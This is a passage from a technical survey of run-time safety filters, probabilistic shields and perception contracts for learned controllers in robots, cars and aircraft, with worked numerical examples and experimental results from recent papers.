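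Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide, with 400 runs for each method. The theoretical upper bound on the share of runs leaving the corridor was 88%, and the actual share was far lower. They then sent a real robot across a slanted, slippery ramp. It consistently left the safe area both without a filter and with a barrier filter that ignored disturbances. With a probabilistic filter based on 5,000 recorded steps, it succeeded in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to confirm a probability, but the experiment shows that an ordinary barrier filter can fail badly when its model omits a large disturbance.

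### Learned equations of motion

Some systems are too complicated for engineers to write equations of motion, so the safety filter has to rely on a network that learns them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) train several networks to predict the next state and the size of the random noise. Where the networks' disagreement is large relative to the noise, the filter treats the model as unreliable and does not plan through that region.

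Elsewhere, the filter calculates a tube around the predicted path. By the theorem, this tube contains every state the real system can reach during the plan, provided that the noise is bounded, the networks do not underestimate it, their average prediction is correct wherever they agree, and engineers know how sharply the dynamics can change. If the tube also ends in a set where a known controller can keep the system safe, the filter can keep replanning indefinitely.

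Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on a simulated cart balancing a pole, and all 100,000 simulated paths stayed inside the tube. For their tests of reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, they used a simpler calculation that loses the formal guarantee. That version still resulted in fewer violations than an earlier filter based on neural networks, and the learned controllers performed about as well. As before, the method can fail because the networks' predictions can agree and still be wrong.

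Another approach is to learn the safety margin and correct it during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a network to score how safe each action is. After every step, the filter compares the score with a new estimate based on the next observation. If the scores have been too high, the filter requires a higher score before it lets the main controller act.

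Their theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the share of steps on which the score is too optimistic by more than the current allowance is at most a chosen α. In one experiment α was 0.2, which allows such errors on up to one step in five. The theorem does not bound collisions, because the new estimate comes partly from the same network and the fallback has not been proven safe. This guarantee is much weaker than a bound on the loss at every step. In a simulated car with random changes in speed and steering, the network scored an average of 17.8 of the roughly 600 steps per run as unsafe without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with the adaptive one.

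### Allowing for a wrong noise distribution

Engineers may have estimated a distribution from past data but suspect that conditions have changed. A distributionally robust filter protects against every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such a filter on gatekeeper. They consider all distributions that result from moving each simulated sequence of disturbances by at most a distance r.

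If moving a sequence by r changes a path's safety margin by at most Lr, then any path that could become unsafe has a margin of at most Lr in the original simulation. The probability of a margin that small is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability under every distribution in the range. For each candidate switching time, the filter simulates many paths, counts those with margins of at most Lr, and adds an allowance for sampling error.

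Each time the filter approves a new switching time, the resulting plan keeps the system safe indefinitely with probability at least 1 − ε, at a stated statistical confidence. This holds only if the fallback has its own probabilistic guarantee, the true distribution is within distance r, and the value of L is correct. The guarantee applies to each approval separately, so the risk can accumulate over a journey with many approvals.

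Cherenson and colleagues first tested a simulated vehicle that cannot stop, so its fallback is to circle. Their filter kept the vehicle safe in 96% of runs from 25 random starting states, compared with 16% for the original gatekeeper. A distributionally robust planner achieved 28%, counting unsolvable planning problems as unsafe, and took 7.3 seconds per decision instead of 0.02. In later tests with a racing car and an F-16, the fallbacks were not proven safe, so the guarantee covered only the simulated horizon, which was half a second for the car and 3.3 seconds for the aircraft. The F-16 filter allowed a 5% failure probability (ε) per approval, but 12% of flights failed. This is consistent with the theorem because ε applies to each approval, so engineers should not read it as the failure rate of a flight.

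A similar problem arises when the network can propose another action after a rejection. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider a check that wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. They instead calculate a set of allowed actions and control the probability that it contains any unsafe one, so the guarantee holds however the network chooses from the set. Barrier-function filters already work this way when the model is correct and the state is known.

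### How much the filter restricts the system

When Cherenson and colleagues reduced ε to 0.01, their circling vehicle used the fallback the whole time and never reached its goal. The performance loss in other tests varied widely.

| Simulated test | Failures without filter | Failures with filter | Cost of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 50 half laps (Cherenson and colleagues) | 24% | 8% | Average speed fell from 52.5 to 51.6 m/s |
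| F-16 in a canyon, 50 flights (Cherenson and colleagues) | 60% | 12% | Average speed fell from 200 to 194 m/s |
| Five vehicles at an intersection, 100 cases (Park and colleagues) | 15% | 0% | Filter intervened in 38% of cases |
| Car steering by camera, 1,000 steps per run (Huriot and colleagues, α = 0.1) | 287 unsafe steps | 20 unsafe steps | Goals reached per run fell from 5.9 to 0.8 |

At the intersection, the filter intervened in at least 23 cases that would have ended without a collision. Park and colleagues offer a partial guarantee against such interventions. Their filter applies the network's action, then samples N sequences of later actions and intervenes only if all of them are unsafe. If more than a fraction ε of the sequences it could sample were safe, the chance that all N would be unsafe would be less than (1 − ε)^N. An intervention is therefore strong evidence that few of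 the sequences it could sample are safe.

Their theorem requires

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/c) + 1),

where c is the accepted chance of an intervention when the safe share exceeds ε. For ε = 0.1 and c = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 757 samples. The direct calculation needs only 350, since 0.9³⁵⁰ is already below 10⁻¹⁶.

How much the filter intervenes depends on how it generates its samples. In a test by Park and colleagues with 757 samples, the filter intervened at 4,672 positions on a grid when its sampling method explored several separate routes, and at 5,730 when the method concentrated on a single route. Both methods satisfied the bound. In a separate run, the robot with the narrower search got stuck before reaching its goal. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness, because a filter that never samples the safe route can satisfy the guarantee and still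 block the robot.

Larger disturbances also make it more likely that no command satisfies the filter's condition. In the corridor simulation of Mestres and colleagues, the condition that used only the mean became infeasible at a noise level of 0.03, while one based on recorded samples stayed feasible until 0.21. Their theory places no limits on the commands, so with real motors the conditions could become infeasible at lower noise levels. Some filters relax the safety condition and penalise violations, as Frauenknecht and colleagues did in their experiments, but this gives up the guarantee. A predictive filter can instead continue with its last verified plan. If its model still holds, the car stops earlier than necessary but does not hit the obstacle.

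## Removing unsafe choices with shields computed from a finite model

A safety filter can correct a braking command because the command is a number and can usually be made slightly stronger. Other learned components choose from a short list, such as the five advisories of ACAS Xu, and there is no useful compromise between a left turn and a right turn. Engineers can constrain these components with a shield, a run-time mechanism that removes disallowed actions from the list. Most research on shields concerns policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) trained by reinforcement learning. This training works by trial and error, which means taking actions with unknown consequences, so engineers often want the shield in place during training too.

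### Markov decision processes

Engineers compute a shield from a Markov decision process, the kind of model used to produce the ACAS Xu tables. The model has a finite set of states, a list of actions for each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, which training is designed to maximise, and the engineers mark some states as unsafe.

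For example, suppose a delivery robot has to go down one floor. The lift is slow but carries no risk. The ramp is fast, but the robot skids on it 5% of the time. When it skids, it can brake or steer. Braking ends in a crash 20% of the time, and steering 10% of the time.

The shield needs β(s), the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. This is 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

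β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

In a skid, β is 10%, because steering is the better choice. The ramp therefore has a risk of 5% × 10% = 0.5%. In larger models, states can lead back to one another, so a computer starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. They approach β from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a method that also calculates an upper bound. (Their algorithm listing prints "max" where the definition correctly has "min".)

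A simple shield allows an action if its risk, Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′), is at most some threshold. With a threshold of 2%, the robot may use the lift or the ramp. In a skid, neither action meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback, usually the least risky action. With a threshold of zero, only the lift remains. This classical, zero-risk shield guarantees that the robot never crashes, and it never interferes with a perfectly safe policy. But it can block nearly everything when most useful actions carry a tiny risk, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) extended shields to Markov decision processes with tolerated risks.

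### Why safe steps can add up to an unsafe run

If the robot uses the ramp 20 times in a working day, its chance of crashing that day is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%, even though every use passes the 2% check. The check assumes that the robot will take the least risky actions from then on, but nothing forces it to do so.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated power management system that serves requests until its battery runs out. The experiment tested a policy trained without regard for safety and limited the risk over a whole run to 5%.

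| Shield | Risk of a whole run | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | All |
| Limit on the risk added by each action | 47.9% | All |
| Classical | 0% | 77.1% |
| Built from recorded runs | 5.0% | 84.8% |

The limit on each action had no effect, and neither did the limit on the run when it was 1% or 20%. The paper's own shield, the last in the table, starts as a classical shield. A program then goes through choices from recorded runs and permits each one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. Engineers can also extend the shield between runs, but extending it after every step is unsafe, even though each version is safe by itself.

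### Carrying a risk budget

The 2025 construction by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues adds a number to the state, the risk budget, which is the probability of failure still permitted from now on. The policy chooses an action and also declares a budget v(s′) for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ current budget, and v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

The second condition ensures that the system never enters a state with too small a budget for even its safest action.

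Suppose the robot starts the day with a budget of 2%, always steers when it skids, and declares the same budget y′ for every outcome without a crash. Using the ramp then requires 0.005 + 0.995y′ ≤ y, where y is the current budget. The budget falls to 1.51% after the first use, then to 1.01%, 0.52% and 0.015%. The shield lets the robot use the ramp four times, with a total crash risk of 1.99%. After that, the robot has to take the lift, unless it chooses at random, in which case it could use the ramp a fifth time with a probability of 3%.

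The starting budget bounds the risk of the whole run. β is 1 in an unsafe state, so a crashed robot has a budget of 1. All other budgets are at least 0, so the probability of a crash within n steps is at most the average budget after n steps. The shield keeps this average from rising, so the probability is at most the starting budget for every n.

The policy has to declare its budgets in advance because the shield observes only what actually happens. In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, a robot goes to the east hall or the west hall with equal probability, and each hall has a shortcut with a 4% crash risk. Using the shortcut in only one hall gives a total risk of 2%, which meets the limit, but using it in both gives 4%, which does not. When the robot proposes the shortcut in the east hall, a shield without declared budgets has no information about what the robot would have done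 in the west hall. If the shield allows the shortcut in both halls, it permits an unsafe policy. If it blocks the shortcut in either hall, it interferes with the safe policy that uses only that shortcut. Heck and colleagues prove that some model has this problem for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. Declared budgets solve it because the policy can assign 4% to the east hall and nothing to the west, which averages 2%.

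Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield in simulated games and a data-streaming task, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest environment was a version of Pacman with over 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded policies stayed within the limits throughout training and earned considerably more reward than two established methods that enforce constraints without a shield. But the engineers had to know all the safety-relevant transition probabilities.

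### Estimating a risk from trials without a crash

Engineers usually have to estimate these probabilities from data. Suppose the robot has gone down a ramp 100 times without crashing. The estimated crash probability is 0/100 = 0, so a shield that relied on it would allow the ramp whatever the threshold. But if the real risk were 1%, the robot would still complete 100 trials without a crash more than a third of the time.

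If the true crash probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no crash in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out every p for which this chance is below a small number α. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α, so the upper bound is

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure case of the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and 100 trials without a crash give an upper bound of 2.95%, so a shield with a 2% threshold blocks the ramp. After 200 trials without a crash, the bound is 1.49% and the shield allows it. The bound first falls below 2% at 149 crash-free trials.

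With k crashes, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer crashes equals α. One crash in 200 trials raises the bound to 2.35%, and the shield blocks the ramp again. The engineers must choose the number of trials in advance, because if they keep testing until the bound falls below 2%, the true confidence is lower than 95%.

### Shields for interval models

An interval model gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the risk budget to such models. Its shield accepts a choice only if the budget condition holds for every set of probabilities within the intervals that adds up to 1.

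For example, suppose that, based on the data, taking the ramp has a 0 to 2% chance of an immediate crash, a 2 to 12% chance of a skid, and an 85 to 97% chance of a safe descent. In the worst case, the robot crashes immediately 2% of the time, skids 12% of the time, and descends safely the remaining 86%. If 10% of skids end in a crash, the total crash risk is 3.2%. A robust shield with a risk limit of 2% therefore blocks the ramp, even if the best estimate of the total risk is 0.5%.

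The soundness theorem states that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk of a whole run in the real system within the limit, both during and after training. The theorem follows from the budget argument, because the true probabilities are among those the shield has already checked.

The intervals come from random data, so some may be wrong. If each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, and the model has ψ transitions, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most ψτ. The theorem therefore applies with confidence 1 − ψτ. If the model has 1,000 transitions, 95% confidence requires τ = 0.00005.

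Dividing the confidence in this way requires more data. The June paper uses two-sided intervals, which divide τ equally between the lower and upper limits, so the upper limit after n trials without a crash is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). For a single transition at 95% confidence, the upper limit is 3.62% after 100 trials and 1.83% after 200. Lowering it to 2% takes 183 trials for a single transition, but 525 trials of each action in each state if the model has 1,000 transitions.

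The statistical method matters even more. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build interval models from a fixed set of recordings using Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(2/τ)/(2n)) to the estimate. For a single transition with an estimate of zero, lowering the upper bound to 2% takes about 4,600 trials instead of 183. They chose this inequality for its simplicity and note that other methods can give tighter intervals.

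They ran each method 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. With small datasets, policies that used their shield generally performed better than those without it. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average run without a shield. But the shield checks each action separately and ignores risks already taken, so its theorem does not bound the risk of a whole run.

### The reward lost to caution

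A robust shield may block policies that are actually safe. For a finite system whose total reward always lies between −B and B, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best shielded policy earns at most

2B(e + ηH/(κ + ηH))

less than the best safe policy. Here e measures the error in calculating β for the interval model, and is zero if the calculation is exact. η is the largest difference between the true probabilities for an action and any the intervals allow. H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the system either fails or reaches a region where it can no longer fail. κ is a safety margin: some policy must keep the worst-case risk at least κ below the limit.

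No two policies can differ by more than 2B, so the result is useful only if the expression in brackets is well below 1. With e = 0, κ = 0.01, H = 100 and η = 0.001, it is 0.91, which is too close to 1 to be useful. Reducing it to 0.09 requires η = 0.00001, and estimating probabilities that precisely takes an enormous amount of data. The general formula for H is also very pessimistic. For a model with ten states, including those that track the safety requirement, and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, it gives 100 billion steps. The theorem proves that the loss disappears as the estimates improve, but engineers have to measure the loss at realistic sample sizes by experiment.

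Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields in two versions each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95%. The robust shields met the required safety level in every case where a shield could be built. With small samples, the reward was lower, and in one version of Pacman the probability intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. With large samples, the reward was close to that obtained with a shield based on the true probabilities. A shield based on simple estimates often led to a high reward but frequently violated the safety limit with small and medium samples.

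Each safety measurement used only 15 runs. By the zero-failure formula, 15 runs without a violation show only that the risk is below 18%. They cannot confirm a limit of 1%, so the evidence for such a limit is the theorem. The experiments are more informative about the simple estimates, because a few runs are enough to reveal frequent violations.

### Collecting the data safely

The June experiments took their samples from a simulator, where crashes do no harm. A team without a simulator has to collect data on the real system before it has a reliable shield. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026). Their program starts with no data, trains the policy under a shield, and recalculates the intervals and the shield every 1,000 runs.

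A cautious shield can prevent its own improvement, because it blocks untested actions as well as dangerous ones, and blocked actions produce no data. Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it, which provides more data but may cause accidents. Brorholt and colleagues mostly use robust shields, but let the program ignore the shield and take a random action 5% of the time. Without these unshielded actions, the policies in two of their five tasks missed better routes. But the actions also leave training without a safety guarantee, since a run of 100 steps contains five of them on average.

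The finished policies were not always within the limit either. The shield allowed a 5% risk, but in an aircraft collision task 8.3% of the runs were unsafe. The shield ignores past risk, chooses among the least risky actions when none meets the limit, and by default uses intervals without a statistical guarantee. Robust shields could also be less safe than optimistic ones, because they kept the policy on the first tolerable route it found. (The study also tests Hoeffding intervals, but prints the margin without its square root. Anyone who copied that formula would get intervals that are far too narrow.)

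These shields calculate risk over a fixed number of future steps, and the results depended heavily on that number. In the "crossroads" task, the policy chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. In the "gravity" task, it collects rewards near a source of gravity that can pull it in.

| Steps considered | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
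|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a 75-step horizon did no better than running without one. Engineers therefore need either to know how long a bad choice can take to cause harm, or to calculate the risk over the whole run, as the risk-budget shields do.

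### Assumptions about the model

Every shield depends on how the engineers divide the world into states. They can leave out details that do not affect safety, such as the coins the player collects in the Pacman shields. But situations with different risks must not share a state. Suppose the robot crashes on 0.5% of descents when the ramp is dry and 5% when it is wet, and 90% of the trials were on dry days. The average crash rate is 0.95%, so with enough data a shield with a 2% threshold allows the ramp even when it is wet. Engineers can detect the mistake by comparing crash rates on wet and dry days if someone recorded the weather. Adding wetness to the state fixes the mistake but divides the same data among more states.

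The shields by Galesloot and colleagues and by Brorholt and colleagues also require a complete list of possible transitions. If the engineers never considered that the ramp's barrier could close on the robot, the model gives this event a probability of exactly zero. The alternative in the June paper is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If this minimum is 1% and all the trials of an action have the same outcome, 368 trials are enough to rule out any other outcome at 95% confidence. Data cannot prove the minimum itself, and a rare fault may well be less likely than 1%. If an outcome missing from the model occurs, it shows that the assumption has failed, but this warning comes too late if the outcome is a crash.

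Finally, the probabilities must stay the same. If the robot's tyres wear down, old trials no longer show how it behaves on the ramp, but including them still narrows the intervals. To detect such changes, engineers should monitor events that are more frequent and less harmful than crashes. If the model puts the probability of a skid between 2% and 12%, and the robot skids on 30 of its next 100 descents, they should stop using the ramp and re-estimate the model from new data.

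## Applying the constraint when the system's state is itself estimated by a network

A filter calculates C(x) from the state it receives. In the braking car, wheel sensors measure the speed well, but a network may estimate the gap from camera images. If the estimate is wrong, the filter can apply the constraint correctly and still approve a command that leads to a collision.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the network reports a gap of 36 m when the true gap is 34 m. The filter allows an acceleration of −4.31 m/s². Half a second later, the car is doing 17.8 m/s and has 24.5 m left, but it needs 26.5 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle at almost 5 m/s.

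Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, produced this failure with a four-legged robot walking past two obstacles. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers shifted its position estimate a further 15 cm sideways. The robot collided in three of ten trials with a standard barrier-function filter, and in none of ten with a filter that allowed for both errors. Ten trials without a collision show only that the risk is below 26% at 95% confidence, and the researchers knew roughly how large the errors would be. The position estimate came from motion sensors, but a filter that relies on a network's estimate from camera images has the same weakness.

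Engineers cannot remove this weakness by specifying the right estimate for every image, because no formula says which images show a pedestrian. They can, however, limit how far the estimate may be from the truth. At 20 m/s, the braking condition for a gap of d metres is

a ≤ −43 + √(48d − 231).

The limit becomes stricter as the gap shrinks, so a filter only has to check the shortest possible gap. If the measured gap of 36 m is exact, the filter allows commands between −6 and −4.31 m/s². If the true gap may be up to 2 m shorter, the upper limit drops to about −5.57 m/s². If it may be up to 3 m shorter, the limit is −6.22 m/s², which is beyond full braking at −6 m/s², so no command is allowed. The car then brakes fully, which prevents a collision only if the true gap is at least 33.3 m. If the filter had accounted for the 3 m error from the start, it would have restricted the network sooner,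 and the true gap could not have fallen below 33.3 m at this speed.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which errors are acceptable in each situation. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a map M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates the network may return. For every state in the invariant set, the contract must meet two conditions:

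- Conformance: in all the environmental conditions it covers, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: for every estimate in M(x), the controller's response keeps the system in the invariant set.

These conditions prove safety by induction. If the system is in the invariant set, conformance puts the estimate in M(x), and correctness then keeps the next state in that set.

For the car, M(x) could contain every estimate up to 2 m above the true gap. The controller subtracts 2 m from each estimate, so the gap it uses is never longer than the true one. It then applies the braking condition, or brakes fully if no command meets it. Any command allowed at a shorter gap is also allowed at a longer one, and full braking is safe everywhere in the invariant set, so the contract is correct. Engineers still have to test conformance, which they can do by comparing the network's estimates with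 laser measurements.

The contract has to hold only in states the system can reach, but those states depend on the network's errors, which the contract is supposed to limit. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of aircraft that land by camera, explains why this does not make the argument circular. Engineers can start with a very crude set that certainly contains all reachable states, fit the contract there, and use it to prove a much stronger requirement. For the car, the crude set might contain all speeds up to its top speed and all gaps within camera range.

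Engineers usually have to fit M to recorded pairs of true states and estimates, because nobody can describe mathematically how every scene becomes an image. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) fitted the relation in the opposite direction, from an estimate to a set that should contain the true state. They trained a network to output an ellipsoid, with one penalty for leaving out the true state and another for making the ellipsoid large. The second penalty keeps the network from outputting the whole space.

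Sun and colleagues tested the method on a quadcopter that located its landing pad by camera. Most of the error arose because the camera and the motion-tracking system were not synchronised. On test data, the ellipsoid failed to contain the true position less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that used the ellipsoids landed the quadcopter safely, while one that used only the single estimate did not. They also prove a bound on the rate of such failures, but it contains a term proportional to √(p/N) for p network parameters and N training examples, so it is usually too weak to be useful unless the examples far outnumber the parameters.

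### Acting on the riskiest possible state

In operation, the car has only the estimate y, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract. The set

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

contains every true state that could have produced y. With the 2 m contract and an estimate of 36 m, it contains all gaps of 34 m or more. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one.

This keeps the system safe if the network conforms to the contract and the engineers have ranked the states correctly by risk. Any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The true state is in M⁻¹(y), so it is no riskier than the state the controller acts on, and the command chosen for that state is also safe in the true one.

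Positions in a lane are harder to rank by risk than gaps, where shorter is always riskier. In an example from the study, risk is the distance from the lane centre, so cars one metre to the left and one metre to the right of the centre have the same risk. But they need to steer in opposite directions, and a command that is safe for one may take the other out of its lane.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator. A car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, using one network to detect vehicles and another to detect lanes. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. For the inverted contract, they trained a Bayesian neural network, which has random weights, so it gives a range of answers for the same input. They trained and validated it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours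 of driving.

With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the networks, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather, and it crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and kept the original nine safe. In those 33 scenarios, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the correction did not achieve safety by making the car drive much more slowly.

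In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the calculated set, so the theorem did not apply. On test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. The effect of these misses depended on the steering controller. The correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, but in only 12 and 6 with the other two.

### Split conformal prediction

Instead of training a set and then finding out how often it misses, engineers can choose the miss rate first. Split conformal prediction calculates the matching error bound from calibration examples that they have kept out of training. For the car, each example is an image with a measured gap, and its score is the estimated gap minus the true one. The engineers sort the N scores from lowest to highest. For a miss rate of at most α, the bound is the score at rank

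k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. The method assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1. The chance that it is no higher than the k-th calibration score is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This calculation requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

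If k is greater than N, there is no score at that rank and the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires (N + 1)(1 − α) ≤ N, or

N ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miss rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 calibration examples. With exactly 999, k is also 999, and the bound is the largest error in the set. If that error is 2 m, the car can use the 2 m allowance.

When the network overlooks a pedestrian, it reports a clear road, which amounts to overestimating the gap by an infinite distance, so that example's score is infinite. One such score among the 999 examples makes the bound infinite. With 1,999 examples, the method can leave out the highest score, so the bound stays finite if the network overlooked only one pedestrian.

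A miss rate of 0.1% is still high for a car that makes two decisions a second, because it permits an average of 7.2 misses an hour. To limit the chance of any miss in an hour to 1%, engineers could divide the risk equally among the 7,200 decisions, but this would take 719,999 calibration examples. They can instead treat a whole journey as one example and use its largest overestimate as the score. They then need only 99 hour-long journeys, but the bound will be larger because each score is the largest of 7,200 errors.

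### What the average leaves out

The guaranteed miss rate is an average over all inputs and does not hold for each condition separately. Suppose 5% of the images show fog, and the network exceeds the error bound in 2% of those images and in none of the others. The overall miss rate would still be 0.1%, but a car driving through fog would face twenty times that rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If the bound is the largest of 999 independent calibration errors, the zero-failure formula gives a 37% chance that new errors will exceed it more than 0.1% of the time. With 2,995 examples, the chance falls to 5%. If operating conditions differ from those during calibration, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies, although adaptive methods can adjust the bound as errors come in.

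Engineers can calculate a separate bound for each condition that can be recognised while driving. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, identify conditions that affect pedestrian detection in automated parking, including five levels of fog and three of rain. Bounding the miss rate at 0.1% in each of the 15 combinations of fog and rain would require at least 14,985 examples, before counting snow, lighting or the angle of the sun.

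Geng and colleagues instead calculate a separate error bound for each region of the state space. In one test, a simulated car had to climb a hill while a network estimated its position from blurred images. The network's errors varied greatly with the car's position. The researchers divided a total risk of 5% among the regions, calculated the bounds from 1,500 runs, and used them to compute the sets of states the car could reach over 90 steps. By their theorem, these sets contain the car's whole path with at least 95% probability.

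With seven regions, the total width of the sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds vary over time. But the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two regions the sets were much wider than with the earlier method. For a small racing car with a laser scanner, the best result was less than 1% smaller than the earlier method's. Regional bounds are therefore most useful where the error depends strongly on position, and they don't help with fog, which can occur in any region.

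### When the possible states call for different commands

In the braking example, the shortest possible gap determines the command. Steering around an obstacle is harder, because the car may need to steer left from one possible position and right from another. A filter that accepts only commands safe in every possible state may then find none, or make the car hesitate in front of the obstacle.

Another approach is to apply the barrier condition at the estimated state and add a safety margin. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) derived such a margin for learned perception and studied how the worst-case error depends on the density of the training data. Rober and colleagues point out that larger errors make it harder to find a barrier function that meets this stricter condition.

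Their own filter combines the two approaches. It uses the estimated state for the part of the barrier condition that depends on the command, and takes the worst case over all possible states for the rest. It can then check whether the chosen command meets the condition in every possible state. They also trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation. The network is faster but has no guarantee.

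They compared the filters in 1,000 simulated quadcopter flights each. At a medium error level, the results were as follows:

| Allowance for estimation error | Collisions | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Small fixed margin | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Command safe in every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
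| Combined filter | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The fixed margins failed because they did not grow with the error. Requiring safety in every possible state prevented all the collisions but took about twenty times as much computing time as the combined filter.

No filter can be both safe and useful if a dangerous state looks the same as a harmless one. Wan and colleagues prove this for any action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let r be the chance that the filter allows an unsafe action in the dangerous state, and b the chance that it blocks the action in the harmless state. Let δ measure how well the observations distinguish the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they are never confused. Then

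r + b + δ ≥ 1.

In the dangerous state, the filter allows the action with probability at most r. Changing to the harmless state can raise that probability by at most δ, so 1 − b ≤ r + δ.

Suppose low sun makes an empty road look exactly like a road with a pedestrian on it. If the filter lets the car coast towards the pedestrian at most 0.1% of the time, it must forbid coasting on the empty road at least 99.9% of the time. Even with δ = 0.9, it must forbid coasting there at least 9.9% of the time. Engineers can add a radar to increase δ, or fence off the road so that pedestrians cannot enter. Otherwise, the car must choose a command that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down, or use its fallback.

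Wan and colleagues also show that if such a filter allows only actions that are safe in every state in the estimated set, and checks this without randomness, the chance of a violation during a run is at most Γ + η. Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside that set, and η is the remaining risk from the fallback and the rest of the design. Γ must account for errors in all the estimated quantities together. If a state has 13 quantities, each with a separate 95% interval and independent errors, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

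Γ must also remain valid if engineers replace the driving network, which proposes the actions. A conformal bound calibrated on one driving network's journeys may not hold for another, because the new network may take the car into situations where the perception errors are larger. Engineers who retrain the driving network therefore have to check the error bound again, even if the perception network has not changed.

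### Small aircraft with degraded satellite navigation

A designer can use the worst-case state either to check a network's action or to replace the network's input. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares these uses in simulated city air traffic. Each run had about 65 small unmanned aircraft on crossing and merging routes. Every second, a network on each aircraft chose whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Zongo and Wei had trained the network with accurate positions. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 m of each other.

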